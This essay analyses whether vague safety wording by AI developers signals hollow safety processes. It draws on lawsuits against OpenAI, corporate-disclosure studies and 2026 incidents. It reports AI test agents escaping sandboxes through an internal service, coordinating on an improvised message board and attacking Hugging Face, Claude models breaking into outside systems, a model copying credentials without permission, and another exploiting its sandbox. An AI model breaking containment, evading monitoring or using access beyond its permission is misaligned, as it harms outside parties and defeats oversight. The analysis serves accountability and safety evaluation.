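The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed the two companies. An investigation is not an accusation, and both reports describe an inquiry into possible harm to consumers, which is broader than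 whether the companies' safety claims were true.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026).

Florida also alleges that OpenAI's assurances about ChatGPT's reliability are false. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the complaint cites an international study in which about 45% of answers to questions about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. The figure covers several AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, so it isn't ChatGPT's own error rate. It also can't refute an assurance of reliability unless the assurance implies a maximum error rate.

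In October, at least eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Much of the dispute may depend on what "adequate" means, because OpenAI can presumably show that it tested ChatGPT. The states would have to show that the testing fell short of what OpenAI had led consumers to expect. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) describes some of these, including reminders to take breaks and safeguards to reduce teenagers' exposure to content about self-harm.

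California's suit, filed on November 16 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, concerns statements that are easier to test. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI gave assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (sealed-off research environments) strong enough to keep them from breaking out and causing damage. The complaint's introduction paraphrases these assurances instead of quoting them, and OpenAI's exact words could matter a great deal. An escape would disprove "our sandboxes prevent escape" but not "we test models in sandboxes."

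California alleges that both assurances were misleading. According to the complaint:

- The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.
- OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment.
- OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

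If the last allegation is accurate, it would be strong evidence against a claim that the sandboxes were secure. It would be weaker evidence against a claim of "robust" monitoring, since a company might have detected most of those incidents itself. OpenAI had said in October that its review of misaligned models found nothing close to the July incident. Both could be true, because the allegation concerns the number of incidents and OpenAI's statement concerns their severity.

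California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition law is useful to the state because it isn't limited to catastrophic risks. The nuisance claim is about the danger OpenAI allegedly created, so careful wording would do little to defeat it.

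### Whether liability rewards vagueness

There is a fairly strong case that liability rewards vagueness. It is easier to prove that a number is false than that an adjective is. Publishing one favourable number can oblige a company to publish unfavourable ones, as it did for Massey. Under SB 53, a precise promise creates a legal duty that a vague one doesn't. A spokesperson can also avoid making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk by not discussing the subject.

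One reply is that a large developer covered by SB 53 must say something about its assessments and their results. The good-faith exception also makes it safer to publish numbers, because an honest error in a test score would probably not break the law if the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with detailed test records can more easily prove that care than one that wrote "extensive testing" and kept no count. However, the law is better at preventing silence than vagueness, since a vague summary can still satisfy it.

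The other reply is that companies want people to believe them. Courts excuse puffery because they assume that investors ignore it. If that is right, a vague claim gains the company little. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* cites research by Hope, Hu and Lu, who found that investors reacted more strongly to specific risk disclosures and that analysts could use them to assess risk better. Massey promoted its injury rate heavily to investors, who alleged that its share price rose after it released its financial and safety results.

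But Massey's rate was wrong. Companies that want credibility have a reason to publish impressive numbers, accurate or not, and the threat of liability gives them a reason to get those numbers right. Credibility also matters less if the audience doesn't discount vague claims. Professional investors may ignore "extensive red-teaming", but a parent choosing a chatbot for a child may not.

For AI developers, the only evidence so far is a few changes in wording, and their timing doesn't show clearly whether liability caused them. Anthropic replaced many of its if-then commitments in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, and xAI removed two numerical limits in June. Both changes are consistent with liability making promises vaguer, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and its new policy is more precise about when it will publish risk reports. OpenAI had already loosened its framework in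 April 2025, before California passed the law.

In September 2026, with Florida's suit pending and the FTC investigation under way, OpenAI still published numerical thresholds for all eight of its biology tests of Astra. That would be surprising if liability made developers vaguer about everything. The examples better fit the narrower hypothesis that liability makes developers more careful about what they promise, while required reporting and the wish to be believed keep some detail in their test results.

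A researcher could test this by scoring frameworks and system cards from before and after January 2026 separately. Developers with revenue below $500 million would make a useful comparison group, because SB 53 doesn't require them to publish a framework or penalise them for breaking one.

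## Whether vague wording predicts weak conduct in other industries

A reader who distrusts a phrase like "extensive red-teaming" usually suspects that the company did little. That suspicion is reasonable only if companies that write vaguely also tend to behave worse, and there are too few AI developers to tell whether they do. The best available comparison is ordinary company reporting, because thousands of listed companies publish similar documents every year. Researchers have coded these documents for specificity and can compare the wording with events outside them, such as emissions, bad press and security breaches.

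### Counting names, dates and amounts

Since December 2005, American listed companies have had to describe their main risks in a separate section of the annual report. The SEC told them to avoid generic risks that could apply to any company. To measure how well they complied, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, used a program that picks out seven kinds of item: names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, times, and dates. The score is the number of these items divided by the number of words:

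specificity = specific items / total words

| Invented sentence | Specific items | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A fire at one of our main suppliers could delay our products and reduce our profits." | None | 16 | 0 / 16 = 0 |
| "A fire at Norvik Steel's plant in Bergen in March 2025 delayed our products and cost us about $4 million." | Norvik Steel, Bergen, March 2025, $4 million | 20 | 4 / 20 = 0.20 |

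Hope and colleagues leave out filler words in their main version, so the second sentence would score somewhat higher. The average score for 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011 was 0.054, or about five specific items per hundred words. The risk sections grew longer over those years, but the number of specific items grew more slowly than the number of words.

To check the program, Hope and colleagues asked accounting students to rate a sample of risk sections for specificity. The correlation between the students' ratings and the program's scores was 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so the program captures part of what readers mean by "specific" but misses a good deal of it.

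The program has no category for plain counts, which would matter for safety claims. The invented statement about forty testers, which scored 8 out of 8 on the rubric, has 49 words and at most one item the program would recognise ("900 hours", if that qualifies as a time), so it would score at most about 0.02. A sentence that named three partner organisations and a date but gave no results would score far higher. Anyone using this measure on system cards would have to add counts, rates and test conditions to the program's categories.

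### Vagueness and commercial secrets

Some companies have a good reason to be vague because they have commercial secrets to protect. Hope and colleagues used research spending relative to assets as an indicator of how many secrets a company had. Companies that spent more on research wrote less specifically about their risks. Companies with more volatile share prices wrote more specifically, the opposite of what one would expect if vagueness were a sign of a risky company.

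Investors did use the information in specific wording. Share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing of a more specific report. The effect was small, at 0.08 percentage points for a typical difference in specificity (one standard deviation), compared with an average movement of 4%. It came from numerical items, especially sums of money and dates, while the names of people, places and organisations had no clear effect. Hope and colleagues also checked whether companies that write specific reports just have more volatile shares, and found that the 2006 scores did not predict price movements in 2001 to 2004, before the risk sections existed.

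Hope and colleagues also looked at 627 cases in which Morgan Stanley analysts gave an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of a company alongside their main forecast. If analysts understand a company's risks, the gap between the two valuations should be wider for shares whose prices later differ more from the forecast. This was true of companies in the top fifth for specificity but not of those in the bottom fifth.

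These results are about how useful the wording was to readers, but a company can describe its risks clearly while managing them badly. Hope and colleagues also assume that companies may withhold details but don't publish false ones. Massey Energy's injury rate, which was precise but wrong, shows that this assumption can fail.

Hope and colleagues found a significant investor response to specificity only in the half of the sample with little to protect, meaning companies that reported no research spending. The difference between this half and the companies that did report research spending was significant for trading volume but not for prices. AI developers clearly belong with the companies that report research spending. If the pattern holds for them, readers may learn less from differences in how specifically they write than from the same differences between, say, two supermarket chains.

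### The cheap talk index

Studies of climate reporting come closer to the question of conduct, because they compare promises with what companies went on to do. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, trained a language model to find climate commitments in annual reports and to sort them into specific and non-specific ones. "We will reduce our footprint" is non-specific, and "We will cut our factories' emissions by 30% by 2030" is specific. For each company and year, they calculated:

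cheap talk index = non-specific climate commitments / all climate commitments

A report with ten commitments, three of them non-specific, has an index of 0.3. The company could lower this to about 0.13 by deleting two of the vague commitments, without making the rest more precise. A falling index can therefore mean that a company promises less. The same would be true of an index for AI safety frameworks, where developers have dropped commitments as well as reworded them.

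Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World share index. In their summary for investors, they report that climate commitments became almost 20% more common over the period, while non-specific commitments rose by almost 80% relative to specific ones.

In slides presenting the study, Bingler and colleagues report the size of the links between the index, emissions and bad news. A result counts as significant here if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

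| Relationship tested | 2010–2020 | 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Index, and growth in emissions from the company's own operations and purchased energy | −0.10, not significant | 0.07 (not significant) or 0.13, depending on the version of the test |
| Index, and growth in total emissions, including those of suppliers and customers | −0.02, not significant | 0.32 |
| Bad environmental news, and a higher index | 0.15 | 0.19 |
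| Index, and bad environmental news the following year | 0.006, not quite significant | 0.011 |

Over the whole decade, companies that made vaguer promises did not increase their emissions faster. Vagueness is linked to faster growth only in the last four years, and mostly in total emissions, which a company controls less than the emissions from its own operations. The figure of 0.32 is the difference in growth between a company whose commitments are all vague and one whose commitments are all specific. A difference of 0.1 in the index would therefore correspond to a difference of about 0.03 in growth. The slides don't give the unit, but if growth is a proportion, that is three percentage points. The index, country, sector and year together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the growth of total emissions.

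It is also unclear whether vague wording comes before bad news or after it. Bingler and colleagues expected vague promises to precede bad news, as a sign of poor management, and also to follow it, as companies tried to repair their reputation. They found some support for both, so vague wording in a single report could be a warning of bad news or a reaction to it.

Climate Action 100+, a group of investors, presses selected companies about their climate plans, and the companies it targeted had an index about 0.04 lower than similar companies. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary reporting framework, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, had an index about 0.04 higher, though this link was weaker from 2017 on. Signing up to a set of principles evidently didn't guarantee precise promises, much as the White House commitments left AI companies free to stay vague.

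### High emitters that write specifically

Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, used the same kind of language model on 828 American companies and got a different result. They took one recent report from each company, kept the paragraphs that mentioned emissions or climate strategy, and counted the report as specific if more than 40% of those paragraphs were specific. They then divided the companies into eight classes by the volume of their direct emissions. The share of specific reports was 66.3% in the lowest class and 100% in the highest.

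Hassani and colleagues had predicted that high emitters would be vaguer. They nevertheless count this hypothesis as supported, on the grounds that high emitters less often set ambitious targets for cutting emissions. That may be a fair criticism of those companies, but their reports were the most specific in the sample. (Some percentages in the paper's discussion also conflict with its own tables, so its finer details deserve caution.)

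Company size may explain much of the pattern. Big companies tend to emit more, and they can afford staff to write detailed reports. The share of specific reports was 68.5% among the companies with the lowest market value and 95.2% among those with the highest. Sector matters too. Among suppliers, 97.8% of reports were specific, compared with 59.5% among finance companies, which have few emissions of their own to describe.

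This doesn't directly contradict Bingler and colleagues, who measured how fast emissions grew rather than how large they were. A cement maker can have large emissions, report them in detail and be cutting them quickly. The two groups also read different documents. Bingler and colleagues chose annual reports because these are legally binding, which gives companies more reason to be accurate, while Hassani and colleagues used sustainability reports where they could. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) calculate the cheap talk index from single sentences, whereas Hassani and colleagues classify paragraphs, in which one figure might make several vague promises look specific.

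Hassani and colleagues also tried to estimate companies' emissions from the wording of their reports. They concluded that this wasn't feasible without performance data, because companies with very different emissions described themselves in much the same way. They suspect that companies copy one another's style. If so, a report's wording partly reflects what competitors published the year before, and a company could make its reports more specific without changing anything else it does.

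### How much companies talk about climate

Researchers can also judge a company by how much it says. In *Measuring climate credibility?*, Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026) counted how often managers used climate-related phrases in earnings calls, where managers present results to investors and answer questions. They compared these counts with emissions, press coverage and borrowing for 2,707 companies between 2010 and 2021.

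The amount of climate talk in managers' prepared remarks did not predict whether emissions would rise or fall over the next one, two or three years. More climate talk in these remarks was associated with slightly more reports of greenwashing (misleading environmental claims) the following year, but talk in answers to investors' questions showed no such link. Companies may put their most flattering claims into prepared remarks, or those that talk more about climate may give critics more statements to attack. Chortareas and colleagues warn against inferring that the prepared remarks were false.

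The count includes warnings and plain descriptions as well as promises, and it doesn't measure how specific they are, so the result can't refute a link between vagueness and conduct. It does suggest that counting statements, such as a system card's mentions of safety, would be a poor guide to what the developer does.

In the paper's main test, Chortareas and colleagues divided each company's growth in emissions by its earlier climate talk. A high ratio went with less borrowing from banks when they compared companies within the same industry, but the link shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer significant when they compared each company with itself in other years. Most of the apparent effect came from lasting differences between companies, which could have many causes, so comparisons between companies call for caution.

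Bingler and colleagues' results are open to the same doubt. Their tests control for country, sector and year, but not for lasting differences between companies. For example, fast-growing companies might have small reporting departments. They would then write vaguely and emit more each year, and a regulator that required them to write precisely would not reduce their emissions.

### Security warnings and later breaches

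Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI safety because companies describe their precautions against an event that may not happen. In *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk* (2009), the working version of an article published in 2013, Wang, Rees and Kannan asked whether the wording of a company's security warnings could predict a breach.

They searched major American newspapers and two technology news sites for breaches between 1997 and 2008 and found 101, at 62 listed companies. They collected the security warnings from the annual report each company published before its breach. For comparison, they randomly picked 62 companies with no reported breach and took one year's report from each. Many of the reports had no security warning, so they found only 77 warnings, 43 from before a breach and 34 from companies without one.

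A program grouped the warnings by the words they had in common, then sorted the groups by whether a breach had followed. This classified about 77% of the warnings correctly. Warnings with action words such as "implement", "prevent" and "act" mostly came from companies without a breach. Warnings made up of nouns such as "disaster", "failure" and "interruption" mostly came from companies that went on to have one. In its 2006 report, the retailer Kohl's gave a general warning that its systems "may be vulnerable to security breaches".

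This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that wording can predict a bad outcome. But the program sorted by kind of language rather than by specificity. In the terms used for safety claims, "We have implemented measures to prevent attacks" is a vague activity claim, yet it contains two of the favourable words. The result suggests that companies that describe doing something about a risk have fewer breaches than companies that only describe the risk. A rubric that gave both kinds of description a low score would miss that difference.

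The 77% also depends on how Wang and colleagues built the sample. They chose equal numbers of companies with and without breaches, which is a sensible way to study a rare event, but most companies have no reported breach in a given year. The program flagged 80% of the warnings that preceded a breach and 26% of those that didn't. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 companies will have a breach. The program would flag 16 of those 20, along with about 254 of the other 980, so only about 6% of the flagged companies would have a breach. That is three times the rate among all companies, so the wording is informative, but an accusation based on it would be wrong about 94% of the time.

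There are other reasons to doubt the exact figure. With 77 warnings, it would change noticeably if a few cases were different. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of word groups that gave the fewest errors, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it will be on new data. They could count only breaches that reached the press, so a company that never noticed it had been breached counts as safe.

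Share prices showed no clear sign that investors preferred the action-oriented warnings when the annual reports came out. After a breach, shares fell almost four percentage points more at companies whose warnings had lacked action words than at companies whose warnings had included them. That difference is based on only 26 breaches, but it fits the idea that readers find it hard to judge a safety statement before something goes wrong.

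Warnings can also be a sign of risk. *IT Risk Factor Disclosure and Stock Price Crashes*, which covers annual reports from 2006 to 2017, found that the share prices of companies that disclosed more IT risk were more likely to crash later. A company that knows it has a problem has a legal reason to mention it. It would be a mistake to mark down an AI developer for a long section on dangers and reward one that barely mentions them.

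### Whether the findings apply to AI developers

Evidence from other industries gives only weak grounds for presuming that companies with vague wording behave worse. In the climate studies, vagueness was associated with faster growth in emissions in some years but not in others, and the largest emitters were the most specific. In the security study, the helpful signal was the mention of action, which is the easiest thing for a company to add to its text.

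Even a real link of this size would be very hard to detect among AI developers. A correlation of about 0.02 would be statistically significant across 14,584 independent reports, but across the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, it would have to reach about 0.58. Even the correlation of 0.51 between the students' and the program's ratings of the same texts would not be significant in a sample of twelve. Collecting several documents from each developer helps less than it seems to, because a company tends to repeat its own style, as Chae and colleagues saw in model cards.

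The studies also had recorded outcomes, such as emissions in tonnes and dated breaches, although these are less reliable than they sound. In 3,929 cases in Chortareas and colleagues' data, a company's total emissions were exactly the same as the year before, which may mean that someone copied an old figure. AI developers have no equivalent yearly measure. Serious incidents could serve as the outcome, but they are rare, and a developer with good monitoring may report more of them than one that doesn't look for them.

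The law requires annual reports to describe risks in a set section, and investors can sue over false statements in it. AI developers decide how to divide their material between system cards, frameworks, risk reports and blog posts, so a vague passage in one document may have a precise counterpart in another, or in a report that only a regulator sees. SB 53 and the EU's code make the documents somewhat more alike, which should make comparisons fairer from 2026 on.

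Secrecy further weakens the link between vague wording and weak conduct, because AI developers need to keep research from competitors and attack methods from attackers. A vague account of how a developer tests whether its models could help build biological weapons is therefore weaker evidence of poor work than a vague account of who approves a release. Naming the person or committee responsible would help neither competitors nor attackers.

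Any measure that matters to companies will change how they write. Bingler and colleagues cite research by Cao and others showing that companies already adjust their wording for the programs that read it, which is one reason they didn't rely on keywords. An AI developer that knew graders were counting numbers could easily add more of them. Following one developer's wording on one subject over several years, and looking for a loss of detail that new trade secrets can't explain, would be more informative. This comparison removes lasting differences between companies in house style, size and legal advice. Differences of this kind accounted for most of the apparent effect in Chortareas and colleagues' test.

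## Whether vague wording marks a hollow process at AI developers

Because there are so few AI developers, the best evidence comes from cases where later events revealed the process behind a published statement. Unlike a hollow process, a **substantive process** changes something, such as a safeguard or a release date.

### The four combinations

Both hollow and substantive processes can be described in vague or specific wording. The table shows the best example of each combination from OpenAI, which has published a lot about its own failures this year.

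| | Substantive process | Hollow process |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague wording** | The rating for Critical cyber capability: its definition turns on the word "many", but OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release because of it | No clear case |
| **Specific wording** | Automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6, after which OpenAI strengthened the safeguards | Possibly a check on solutions in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test |

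The red-teaming example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, published on June 26, 2026. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time searching for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. With the best one, an attacker could get past all the safeguards and complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then added protections, and the same attack no longer succeeded on any task. The only evidence for this is OpenAI's own account, and the result applies only to that one attack.

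In ExploitGym, a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI wrote in the card that a solution counts only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its internal grader didn't check this. The two statements may describe different set-ups, since the task count is 869 in the card and 898 in the later post. If they describe the same one, the card described a check that wasn't performed, and the sentence about it would still have scored well for specificity.

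Vague wording may go with hollow work more often than the empty cell suggests, because documenting a case means comparing a statement with what happened, and a vague statement gives little to compare. The cell leaves out several states' allegations that OpenAI misled people about how adequately it tests ChatGPT, because allegations don't count as documented cases.

### Reports of shortened testing

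In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had limited its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to a single week to meet a May launch date. One of the newspaper's sources said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners.

The system card for GPT-4o, published that August, is quite specific about the testing. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, had worked on the model between early March and late June. Both accounts can be true, because the outside red-teaming was separate from the tests for catastrophic risks. But a reader who took the red-teaming figures as a sign of unhurried testing would have been misled about the catastrophic-risk tests, which were the ones staff complained about.

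The Financial Times published a similar report in April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described a cut in resources.

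OpenAI released o3 a few days later. Reed and colleagues found that its card was among the most detailed of its time, but readers can't tell from an exact score on a biology test whether the testers had a week or six months. The STREAM standard asks developers to report how long staff had to consider the results, which would be much more useful here than a more precise score.

Short testing isn't necessarily hollow, since a company that automates its tests needs less time. Six months of testing is useless if the company ignores the results. The process is hollow if a bad result could not have changed the launch. The early party is stronger evidence of this than the single week of testing, though a company can still cancel a party it has planned.

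### OpenAI's isolation of its tests

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives exact task counts for its cyber tests. It describes the tests' isolation only in passing, with phrases such as "sandbox environment" and "restricted remote target".

OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj was far more specific a few days later. The Stack describes a 45-minute public talk on July 1 in which he explained how the company contains its agents. It runs them in small virtual machines, each with its own operating system kernel (the core that controls the machine), so an agent that takes over its kernel still doesn't control the physical computer. Bhardwaj said this made escape harder but not impossible.

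A week after the talk, agents working on ExploitGym reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that OpenAI had given them for installing software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later reported that two agents had also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

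The talk was good evidence that OpenAI had put real work into its sandboxes, but poor evidence about the system as a whole. It would have been wrong to infer from the card's brief wording that OpenAI had done no work on isolation. The isolation was inadequate, but a reader who inferred this from the wording would have been right mostly by luck.

OpenAI's monitoring came closer to a hollow process, because it detected problems but changed nothing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, the day after OpenAI published the card, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents using the message board but decided not to stop the test.

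OpenAI responded differently in July. After an outage, it took Artifactory offline on July 5, removed the credentials that agents had been sharing and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to leave messages. Because the process was hollow in June but substantive, though insufficient, in July, it makes more sense to call a particular decision hollow than a whole company.

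Even a perfectly worded card for GPT-5.6 would have covered only a small part of this activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of the rest. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that, judging from the recent incidents, the tests companies publish before a release "maybe have not been representative" of how the companies actually use the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

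### Anthropic's correction of its July account

Anthropic gave a very specific account that turned out to be partly wrong. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because someone had misconfigured the test environment, which belonged to the outside firm Irregular. Anthropic gave precise figures, including the 15 real systems that had run a malicious software package from one of the models.

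In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation that changed several of its earlier conclusions.

| Subject | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three, after a review of 141,006 test runs | Four; the first search had missed some transcripts, and a new search of about 481 million found no others as severe |
| Cause | Closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment | The models had also reasoned with bias and acted recklessly |
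| The newest model, which stopped when it realised its target was real | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since the model continued the attack in most reruns |

The July figures accurately described what the first search had found. But the search was incomplete and Anthropic drew flawed conclusions from it, and readers could not have detected either problem from how specific the figures were. Anthropic said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

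Anthropic also wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits and that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. A system card can describe every audit in detail and still omit a test that nobody thought to run.

OpenAI's cards are generally thinner than Anthropic's. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi called that model's card "a light read" that lacked a lot of what Anthropic includes. Yet both companies' models broke into outside systems. The two cases aren't independent, because OpenAI also reported that its models had reached the internet during tests at Irregular that were supposed to be isolated. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but these cases don't suggest that a more detailed card means better containment.

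### The case for treating vagueness as a warning

The best argument for being suspicious of vague wording is that a team that has done the work has details to report, such as logs, a count of attempts and a list of what went wrong. Writing "74 hours" takes no more effort than writing "extensive". A team that did very little has to stay vague or lie, and a lie could bring legal trouble. Vague wording should therefore be more common among teams that did less work.

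Competition should strengthen this effect. If the developers with the best results publish them, readers will assume that those who stay silent are worse than average, so the best of the silent ones has a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, can continue until only developers with something to hide are still vague.

Unravelling requires that readers know a result exists, notice when it is missing, and can trust the published figures, and that publishing has few downsides for the developer. These conditions hold fairly well for facts such as the number of testers or the length of a test, but poorly for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, where the details may be dangerous.

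### Innocent explanations and how to check them

A developer can have good reasons to be vague, but each reason should leave its own pattern in what the developer does publish.

| Explanation | What a reader should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| Security | Details of attacks are missing, but harmless facts such as dates and numbers of testers are not |
| Commercial secrecy | Methods are missing, but an outside party has seen them and can say whether they matter |
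| Legal advice | Promises and assurances are vaguer than reports of past tests |
| Immature science | The developer says precisely what it doesn't know and why |
| A general audience | A precise version exists in another section or document |

OpenAI has a good security reason to keep its biological threat scenarios secret, but it could still publish results without revealing the attacks. In the GPT-5.6 card, the company reported that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used on related tasks.

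Commercial secrecy is another plausible reason for vague wording. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read their competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn practical methods, so published details do help rivals. An outside party can show whether secrecy is hiding anything important. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI let them publish only 30. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. In an earlier case, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about its tests of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

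Such attestations are useful but not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how well the safeguards had worked, so readers mainly have OpenAI's own account of that.

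Immature science can explain why a developer draws no firm conclusions, but the developer can still report the facts about its tests. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that one measure of how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning seemed to have declined. It added that the decline was highly uncertain because each data point rested on only two to five relevant cases.

An omission is harder to excuse when the subject is harmless. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's 37-page report on the attack leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use or adapt, so it is hard to see how publishing this one would help an attacker. OpenAI didn't respond to a question about it. Forlini suggests that the company may not consider the prompt an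 important security measure, so although the omission is worth asking about, it doesn't justify an accusation.

### How much a vague claim should move a reader

A calculation with invented figures shows how strongly vague wording can suggest a hollow process. Suppose that 40 out of 100 safety processes are hollow, and that developers vaguely describe 80% of the hollow ones and 50% of the substantive ones.

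| | Vague | Specific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Substantive | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Of the 62 vague descriptions, 32 (about 52%) belong to hollow processes, compared with 8 of the 38 specific ones (about 21%). A reader who sees vague wording should therefore raise their estimate that the process is hollow from 40% to about 52%, which is a reason to ask for more information but far from proof.

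The result depends heavily on how often developers describe good work vaguely. The next table changes only that figure.

| Substantive processes described vaguely | Chance of hollowness after a vague claim | Chance of hollowness after a specific claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 14% |
| 50% | 52% | 21% |
| 70% | 43% | 31% |
| 80% | 40% | 40% |

If developers describe 80% of their good work vaguely, a reader can't judge from vague wording whether the process behind it is hollow. Nobody knows the real figure, and it is probably higher for subjects that require secrecy.

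A reader also can't count every vague sentence in a card as new evidence. The same few people may have written all of them in the same house style, so ten vague sentences may be little more evidence than one. In this example, a hollow process is 1.6 times as likely as a substantive one to produce a vague claim. Treating ten vague claims as independent would multiply the odds of hollowness by 1.6 ten times and raise the chance from 40% to about 99%.

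### How grading can corrupt the signal

These figures are based on the assumption that developers write as they would if nobody were grading them. Once a specificity score affects a company's reputation, a developer with a hollow process has a reason to add numbers. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people treat it as a target.

If developers with hollow processes learned to write more specifically and described only 50% of those processes vaguely instead of 80%, vague wording would no longer help identify them, because substantive processes are described vaguely at the same rate. If the rate for hollow processes fell to 30%, a vague claim would mean a 29% chance of hollowness and a specific claim a 48% chance. This could happen if careful developers concentrated on the tests and left less time than the others did for the wording.

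Numbers about activity are the easiest to supply. A company can recruit testers in more countries or run an automated attack for more hours without having to act on the results. GPT-4o's 100 red-teamers and 45 languages would get full marks for quantity even if every complaint about the rushed week was justified. Numbers about outcomes are harder to exploit because they can make the developer look bad, but a developer can still choose an easy test and truthfully report an excellent score.

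Graders can make this harder by giving little credit for quantities reported without an outcome, and by asking about matters that developers haven't prepared for. They also need to avoid creating unnecessary work, because a figure that a developer collects only to satisfy a grader adds to safety clutter.

### Signs that are harder to fake

Reported failures are one sign that a safety process is not hollow, because a developer gains little from publishing results that make its product look bad. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor when working as a coding agent. In one case, the model searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

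A reported failure shows that someone looked for problems and disclosed what they found, but not that anyone fixed them. About two weeks after OpenAI published the credentials case, agents, some of them running on Sol, broke into Hugging Face with the help of exposed credentials. Developers can also make their process look serious by admitting only small faults, so a reader should give more weight to failures that could drive away customers or attract a regulator.

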